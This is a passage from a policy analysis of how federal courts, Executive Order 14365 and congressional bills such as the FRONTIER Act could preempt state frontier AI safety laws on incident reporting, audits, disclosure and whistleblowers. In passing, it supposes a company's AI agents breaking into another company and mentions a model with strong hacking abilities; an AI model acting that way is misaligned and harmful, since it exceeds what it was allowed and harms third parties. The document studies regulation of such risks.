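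In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled against parts of two California technology laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* it found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* it blocked a rule that made online services assess the risk of children seeing harmful content and plan how to reduce it. A frontier AI framework also describes a risk and a plan for reducing it. But it covers risks such as stolen model weights and pathogens, which are not speech as harmful content is, so California can argue that a framework is more like a chemical plant's safety plan.

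The same court drew a more useful line on 9 November 2026, in a case about two climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes the result:

- Companies with more than $1 billion in revenue must still report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy.
- They probably cannot be forced to report emissions from their suppliers and customers.
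- California probably cannot make companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years.

The first emissions reports were due the next day, and the ruling did not change that deadline, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The businesses had also argued that federal law overrode the climate laws and that California was regulating beyond its borders. The trial judge dismissed both claims early in the case, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law*.

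If judges treat frontier AI disclosures like climate disclosures, the requirement to disclose catastrophic risks is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Large developers must summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments in transparency reports, and these summaries resemble the climate-risk reports that California probably cannot require. Incident reporting is much less vulnerable because the reports are short, factual and confidential. The climate ruling suggests that a court could block the risk summaries and leave incident reporting in force.

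SB 53 has one advantage here because companies choose their own thresholds and wording, so none has to publish the state's opinion of its model. If legislators want a standard format, a table comparing measured test results with a company's own limits would be easier to defend than a column for the probability of disaster.

A closer precedent may soon come from xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a trial judge refused to block the law and that the state argues it serves an important interest in transparency. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind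 the federal courts in New York or Illinois.

### Existing federal law and the limits of an order

Federal law also preempts a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. There is almost no federal law on frontier safety for state laws to conflict with. Bullock points out that companies could themselves have brought such claims against the best-known state AI laws, and he knew of none that had by December 2025. Of the four functions, whistleblower protection is the most vulnerable to these claims, because federal rules on trade secrets and classified information already limit what an employee may reveal. Even there, the conflict would affect particular disclosures, and the ban on retaliation would remain in force.

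The president cannot override state AI laws by declaring a conflict, because the Constitution gives federal statutes and treaties, but not executive orders, supremacy over state law. An agency can override state law by regulation, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency did for national banks, but only with power that Congress has given it. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the administration's approach with the Airline Deregulation Act and the Clean Air Act, in which Congress itself displaced state rules.

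Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), does not displace any state law, but it instructs federal officials to make state AI laws harder to pass and enforce until Congress acts. A draft that leaked in November 2025 criticised SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculative. The version Trump signed on 11 December names only a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI-assisted decisions that unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race or sex. After that change, Bullock lowered the likelihood that officials would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

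### What the order has produced

| Task | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Attorney General's memo of 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Unpublished in late April; no clear sign of it since |
| Ban on some broadband money for listed states | 11 March 2026 | No known loss of money over an AI law |
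| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on preemption | 11 March 2026 | Draft for comment, 1 July |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) inquiry into a national reporting standard | 90 days after the list | Waiting on the list |
| Proposed legislation for Congress | None | Four-page framework, 20 March |

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that officials had not finished or announced any of the three tasks due in March. The list still seems to be missing. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on 29 November, identifies the order, the framework and the FTC draft as the main attempts to override state laws that year.

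The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) establishes the task force, but its output is hard to identify. xAI sued over the Colorado law on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case about two weeks later. The department argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to void a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not say whether the filing was the task force's work.

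No court ruled on the equal protection argument. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement law on 14 May, centered on notifying people. The administration got much of what it wanted, although Polis, a Democrat, had disliked the old law enough to support federal preemption to get rid of it. The equal protection argument would not work against the frontier laws, which do not mention discrimination.

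In August the Justice Department backed another xAI lawsuit, against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. A judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A separate Justice Department group coordinates criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

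The FTC draft has a similar target. The agency enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and it argues that a state law that makes a model give untruthful answers conflicts with this ban. Its example was Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Bullock finds the argument weak even against the old law, which prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require false answers. None of the three frontier laws specifies what a model must say.

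The FCC inquiry is the part of the order that most directly targets laws like SB 53, because it could lead to a federal reporting standard that overrides them. But the FCC regulates telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, concluded that using communications law this way would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

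The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. The order covers the part that states meant to spend on things other than building networks, about $21 billion. In June, Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that officials had promised guidance for the summer. In September, officials directed some of the money towards homes and businesses without service and said further guidance was not coming soon, according to *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026).

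Federal officials have attached conditions on internet regulation to BEAD grants. California had until 1 November to accept $1.42 billion on terms that would stop it enforcing its own internet rules for 14 years (Dayen 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). The state took the money but disputed the terms, and it still wants to enforce its rules, including net neutrality (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). A similar condition on AI laws would put California in the same position.

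So far the order has not stopped states from legislating. After Trump signed it, New York rewrote the RAISE Act and Illinois passed SB 315, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. Private pressure may have been more effective. Axios reports that the White House has intervened in Republican-led states to change bills it dislikes.

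### The obstruction doctrine

Frazier had already argued from the founders' principles that developing frontier models is a national matter. Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, offers judges a legal theory for enforcing that view. He starts with *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Washington State refused to let a man run buses between Seattle and Portland, on a road built partly with federal money, because it thought the route already had enough transport. Justice Brandeis, writing for the Court, ruled against the state. Frazier draws three prohibitions from the opinion and matches each with later cases:

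- A state may not shut outsiders out of a market. Mississippi once refused Louisiana milk, with which it found no fault, because the two states had no reciprocal agreement.
- A state may not regulate a subject that needs a single national rule, such as the length of trains.
- A state may not work against a national effort already under way, as Iowa did by limiting the length of trucks on highways that federal money had helped to build.

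The second prohibition is the greatest threat to state frontier AI laws. Frazier reads Congress's silence as a possible sign that only Congress may act, and he accepts that striking down a state law may leave no rule at all. A judge who decided that frontier AI needed a single national rule could strike down state laws serving any of the four safety functions.

In a summary for the Cato Institute, Frazier acknowledges that "no single source endorses this as a formal doctrine" and calls the paper the start of a research project. He relies mostly on dormant commerce clause cases, which *Ross* may also have weakened. He argues that the justices in *Ross* doubted only whether judges can balance moral preferences against economic costs, and left the older rules on market access and uniformity alone. That is a fair reading, at least for cases about trains and trucks.

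The precedents are a poor match for most of what the states require. In *Buck*, Brandeis objected that Washington State was preventing competition rather than promoting safety, but the frontier laws exclude no company from any market. Only four justices joined the main opinion in the Iowa truck case. Seven years after *Buck*, in the ice case dissent now cited in support of state experimentation, Brandeis would have let Oklahoma refuse licences to new ice sellers for much the same reason Washington had given. Frazier could reply that the ice trade was local, whereas the bus line crossed state lines, as frontier AI plainly does. Frazier's doctrine is therefore strongest against a state ban on releasing a model, and adds little against a duty to file a report, which does not obstruct anyone.

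### Limits on federal pressure

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each federal move against state AI laws. Four days after Trump signed the order, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wrote that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as Broadband Breakfast reports. In July, EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state law. EPIC is right that a policy statement can't do so, but its claim is too broad if it means that no agency regulation can ever override state law. The claim also doesn't answer Frazier, because he wants judges to strike the laws down.

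Even Congress cannot give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalising sports betting. Congress may override state law only by regulating private parties, for example by giving them a federal right that state law must respect. It could give developers a right to release models without state audits, but it could not forbid Illinois to pass AI laws. Under *Printz v. United States* (1997), Congress also cannot require state officials to carry out federal programmes. It could therefore invite a state emergency office to receive federal incident reports, as the July FRONTIER Act text did with attorneys general, but could not require the office to act on them.

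The federal government usually gets around these limits by attaching conditions to grants, but courts restrict those conditions too. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, a loss of less than half a percent of South Dakota's budget. In 2012 it found that threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money, more than a tenth of the average state budget, was coercive. California's entire $1.42 billion broadband grant is also less than half a percent of the more than $300 billion the state spends each year, so a coercion claim would probably fail.

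The state would have better arguments about authority. Congress set a formula for distributing the money and did not make funding depend on AI laws. Bullock finds it hard to take seriously the order's claim that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband construction. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down similar conditions that tied transport grants to cooperation with immigration enforcement. But the broadband statute makes officials' decisions unusually hard to challenge, and Bullock thinks the outcome is uncertain.

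The threat to withhold federal money is weakest against the states that have frontier laws. Two conservative lawyers, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, observed during the 2025 moratorium debate that California and New York can afford to refuse the money, while smaller conservative states with large rural populations need it. Legislators in one of those smaller states might drop a bill rather than wait years for the money, even if they expected to win in court.

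## The 2025 moratorium and later attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws by statute, which a president cannot do alone, and some of its members have been trying to do so since May 2025. Their first attempt would have stopped states from enforcing almost all AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules. By late 2026, the leading bills imposed federal duties on developers and let stronger state laws stand.

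### The ten-year ban

The moratorium was a clause in the 2025 House budget bill that would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models or systems in interstate commerce. It exempted general laws that treated AI like other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 to 214.

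President Trump signed the budget bill without the clause on 4 July 2025. If the clause had stayed in, California could not have enforced SB 53 until July 2035. The ban would probably have covered the act's whistleblower section too, because that section applies only to AI developers. The clause would have created no federal duties to replace the state laws it blocked.

Supporters compared the ban with the light regulation of the early internet. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate. Sam Altman of OpenAI told senators in May 2025 that he could hardly imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules.

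Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes. But the Byrd rule lets senators remove provisions that have little to do with spending or taxes, and a ban on enforcing state AI laws looked like one of those. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee therefore made the ban a condition on broadband grants, so states that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, called the new money a "fig leaf" for coercing states and expected the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, to reject the condition, but she allowed it. Cruz maintained that the condition applied only to states that took a share of $500 million in new money, while Democrats argued that the wording also put older grants at risk.

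The moratorium drew opposition from both parties and from the head of an AI company. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the House bill without noticing the moratorium clause, objected to "destroying federalism for 10 years". Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn criticised the clause, as did Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey. According to Transformer, 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that AI was changing too quickly for a ten-year freeze and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

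On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The moratorium would last five years, and states could keep laws protecting children online and people's voices and likenesses, which mattered to Blackburn because Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations. But those laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics pointed out that almost any law restricting an AI product burdens it. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and proposed deleting the moratorium. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

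The margin exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted to delete the clause once his deal had collapsed. But the vote showed that a ban without a federal replacement could not unite even a Republican majority. Nine days later, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) wrote in *The State of State AI Law*, for the Carnegie Endowment, that states could create the feared patchwork if their laws diverged, or lay the groundwork for common standards if they converged. The three frontier laws converged, and sponsors of the later federal bills borrowed from them.

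### The defence bill and the White House framework

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to another must-pass bill, the annual defence authorisation bill, and President Trump publicly urged Congress to set one federal standard. State attorneys general and legislators from both parties objected again, and in early December the leaders gave up on using that bill. The defence act that Congress passed that month covered how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but did not override state AI laws. Trump signed his executive order against those laws the same month.

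The order called for a legislative proposal, and the White House published one on 20 March 2026. In the four-page document, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI models. States would keep general laws, such as those against fraud and harm to children. The proposal included no new federal regulator, so developers would have been free of state duties on frontier AI without taking on comparable federal ones.

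In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) credits the announcement with changing the politics. Representative Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Representative Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to work with him.

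### Three years for laws on "development"

Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Section 121 of the House draft would have stopped states from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could have kept general laws, court remedies for harm, and rules covering models after deployment.

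The draft would preempt state laws in exchange for real federal duties, including outside reviews of large developers. The difficulty was the breadth of the preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the wording could displace the three frontier laws. Trahan's office said it would also displace California's law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner.

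Bullock thought a court would go further. Congress had never used the phrase "specifically regulating" in a preemption clause, so judges would look for similar cases. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the justices ruled that the sales ban in effect regulated their operations. By the same reasoning, a state law on how companies offer chatbots to children might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock listed Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material among the laws the draft would almost certainly displace.

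The draft also left unclear whether states could keep their incident-reporting rules for models that developers use only internally. Its definition of development covers everything a company does to a model before deployment, and in section 121 deployment means making a model "available for use". If that includes use by the company's own staff, states could have kept those rules. Elsewhere in the draft, deployment requires making the model available to a third party, and under that definition the rules would have been overridden. A judge would have had to decide which definition applied to the experimental models behind the Hugging Face break-in.

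House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The White House, by contrast, had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He would have accepted Congress displacing state laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting if it also created strong federal versions of the same duties. His main worry was that if AI's risks became more obvious in 2027 or 2028, states would be unable to respond with new laws, and Congress might not act either.

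### Section 9 of the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan came close to that exchange in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. Section 9 of the House text would bar any state requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. It would expressly leave states free to protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. Trahan's office said the section matched preemption to the functions the act would occupy.

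The July text would preempt state rules for all AI developers but impose federal duties on only some of them. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million of AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework under current California law. Under the July text it would not have to, because it spends less than the federal threshold and California could no longer require a framework. The Under Secretary could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them, so this gap could grow without a vote in Congress.

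Section 9 also prevents states from requiring reports about some events that the federal reporting duty leaves out, such as a "material failure of a safety mitigation". If a filter that blocks questions about weapons stopped working for a week and nobody noticed any harm, the July text might not require a report, and states couldn't either.

The word "new" is also a problem because it is ambiguous. The sponsors say section 9 is aimed at the three existing state laws, but a state attorney general could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not new, so the section only stops states from adding to them. A court could reasonably accept either reading. Congress should name the laws it wants to displace or define "new".

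Section 9 also seems to let states ban deployment, one of the powers best suited to a national rule. New York could apparently restore the deployment ban it dropped from the RAISE Act, because such a ban requires no disclosure, outside audit or incident report. On the plain wording, New York could then stop a release everywhere, even though it could not use its own law to ask for a copy of an incident report. The July text's procedure for emergency orders binds federal officials but not states, though a developer could still argue that a state ban obstructs that procedure.

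Similarly, a state could require a developer to run a biosecurity test itself, since the audit clause covers only evaluation by outsiders, but it could not require the developer to tell anyone the result.

### Who wants preemption

Companies disagree more about what states may do after a federal law passes than about the duties that law should impose. OpenAI's June proposal would have copied the substance of the state laws into federal law and then preempted the states. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that criticised New York's law, has campaigned for a single national standard and helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that supports one. Anthropic opposed the moratorium and backed the Illinois law.

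Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the June draft, preferred the July bill because it was targeted and set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office. Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI, and the Alliance for a Better Future praised the bill in statements collected by Capitol Releases. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argued that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers would cope better. That is a good argument for letting the rules change, but bodies other than a federal agency can also change them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, considered the July bill an improvement on the June draft and asked for further changes.

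### Bills that leave stronger state laws standing

The revised FRONTIER Act, unlike the July text, would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft. The change probably reflects the need for Democratic votes, since an ordinary bill needs some to pass the Senate and House Democrats had rejected the June draft. As recently as September, a Senate draft would have overridden state laws.

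The table shows which parts of state law would survive under each proposal if courts read "new" in section 9 as the sponsors do.

| | Incident reporting | Whistleblower protection | Catastrophic-risk disclosure | Evaluation mandates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 (ten years) | Nothing specific to AI | General laws only | Nothing specific to AI | Nothing specific to AI |
| Senate version, June 2025 | As above in states that took the money; everything elsewhere | As above in states that took the money; everything elsewhere | As above in states that took the money; everything elsewhere | As above in states that took the money; everything elsewhere |
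| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 (three years) | Possibly reports about deployed models | General laws, and probably AI-specific ones | Possibly rules that apply once a model is deployed | Possibly tests after deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 (no expiry) | Nothing specific to AI developers | Everything | Nothing specific to AI developers | Self-testing, and possibly bans on release; no outside audits |
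| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | Stronger state duties | Stronger state duties | Stronger state duties | Stronger state duties |

None of the measures in the table would have overridden the general laws behind California's lawsuit against OpenAI, at least for conduct that is unlawful whether or not a company uses AI.

The last row depends on what counts as stronger. If a federal law requires a report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and New York requires the same report to its own office by the same deadline, New York's rule is additional but not obviously stronger. If a court held that the federal law displaced it, New York officials could lose their copy. Congress could avoid this dispute by stating that a state may always require a copy of whatever a developer sends to the federal government.

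None of these proposals is law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends two days later, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. If Congress preempts these state laws at all, it will almost certainly do so after they are in force.

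### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Congress has preempted state laws on new technologies before, usually by replacing them with a federal rule. Its law on junk email is a close parallel. By 2003 more than 30 states had passed laws against unsolicited commercial email. California had just passed the strictest, which required a recipient's consent in advance and was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. In December 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which let companies email people until they asked to stop, and preempted the California rule before it took effect.

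Congress still let states enforce laws against false or deceptive emails, and state attorneys general could sue under parts of the federal act. The federal rule took effect on the day California's would have, so people were protected just as soon, although less strongly.

The best precedent for a moratorium also comes from internet law. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, without creating a federal tax in their place. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. A tax ban is easy to renew because customers like it and it endangers nobody, but the June draft's preemption clause could also outlast its three-year limit if Congress kept renewing it.

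States can sometimes use one power to achieve what they are barred from doing with another. Only the federal government regulates the radiation safety of nuclear reactors, but in 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California had given an economic reason for it. A state barred from regulating catastrophic AI risk might likewise use its purchasing powers, which section 9 preserves, to require frameworks from developers that want state contracts.

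States also preempt local laws, as California's SB 53 does with recent local rules on catastrophic risk. Without this preemption, San Francisco could have written its own rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both headquartered there. California's legislators therefore accepted the case for uniformity within their state. But they imposed state duties in the same act, so preempting local rules left no developer unregulated.

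### The gap between losing one rule and gaining the next

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have created such a gap. Section 9 has no starting date of its own, so it would have applied as soon as the bill became law, while most of the federal duties would have started later. Suppose the text had become law on 1 March 2027 and the Commerce Department had met every deadline.

| Duty on a large developer | State duty ends | Federal duty starts | Time without a duty |
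|---|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | 1 March 2027 | By 28 August 2027, when the reporting channel is due | Up to 6 months |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | 1 March 2027 | By 28 August 2027 | Up to 6 months |
| Publish and follow a framework | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 12 months |
| Hire an outside auditor | Never starts; Illinois's duty was due on 1 January 2028 | 1 March 2028 | 2 months |

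From the first day, developers would have had to publish a report with each new model and tell the police within 24 hours about an incident that put lives at imminent risk. But if a company's AI agents had broken into another company that April without threatening anyone's life, the first company would have had no working channel for filing the federal report, and no state could have required it to report the incident.

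The dates in the table are the best case. Adequacy reviews by licensed verifiers would start a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If the department licensed nobody, the review requirement would never take effect, and states could not impose their own because section 9 also covers verification. Federal rules can also take years to finish. CISA, for example, still had no final rule on cyberattack reporting four years after Congress asked for one.

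The June draft had a similar problem over a shorter period. It would have preempted state laws on model development immediately, for three years. Developers would have had up to a year to hire a verifier, and the verification section would also have expired after three years, so outside reviews could have been required for as little as two years.

The simplest fix is to delay preemption of each state duty until the matching federal duty takes effect. California could go on receiving incident reports until the federal office began accepting them, and Illinois's audits could continue until the first federal audit was due. This would add little work for developers, because they would already be complying with the state rules. Preemption should begin with an event that anyone can check, such as the opening of the federal reporting channel, because an official could more easily certify too early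 that the federal system was ready.

A delay would not help if the federal office opened on time and later stopped working. Congress could address that by copying the chemicals law, under which states regain their power when EPA misses a deadline. The equivalence clauses in the state acts would also help, because they keep a developer under the state reporting duty until a federal rule qualifies as equivalent.

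Congress should also add a sentence letting states finish cases over breaches that came before the act. Section 9 would stop states from enforcing the displaced duties as well as adopting them. A developer that hid an incident in February 2027 could argue that, from March, California could no longer fine it, and the federal duty would not cover the earlier incident.
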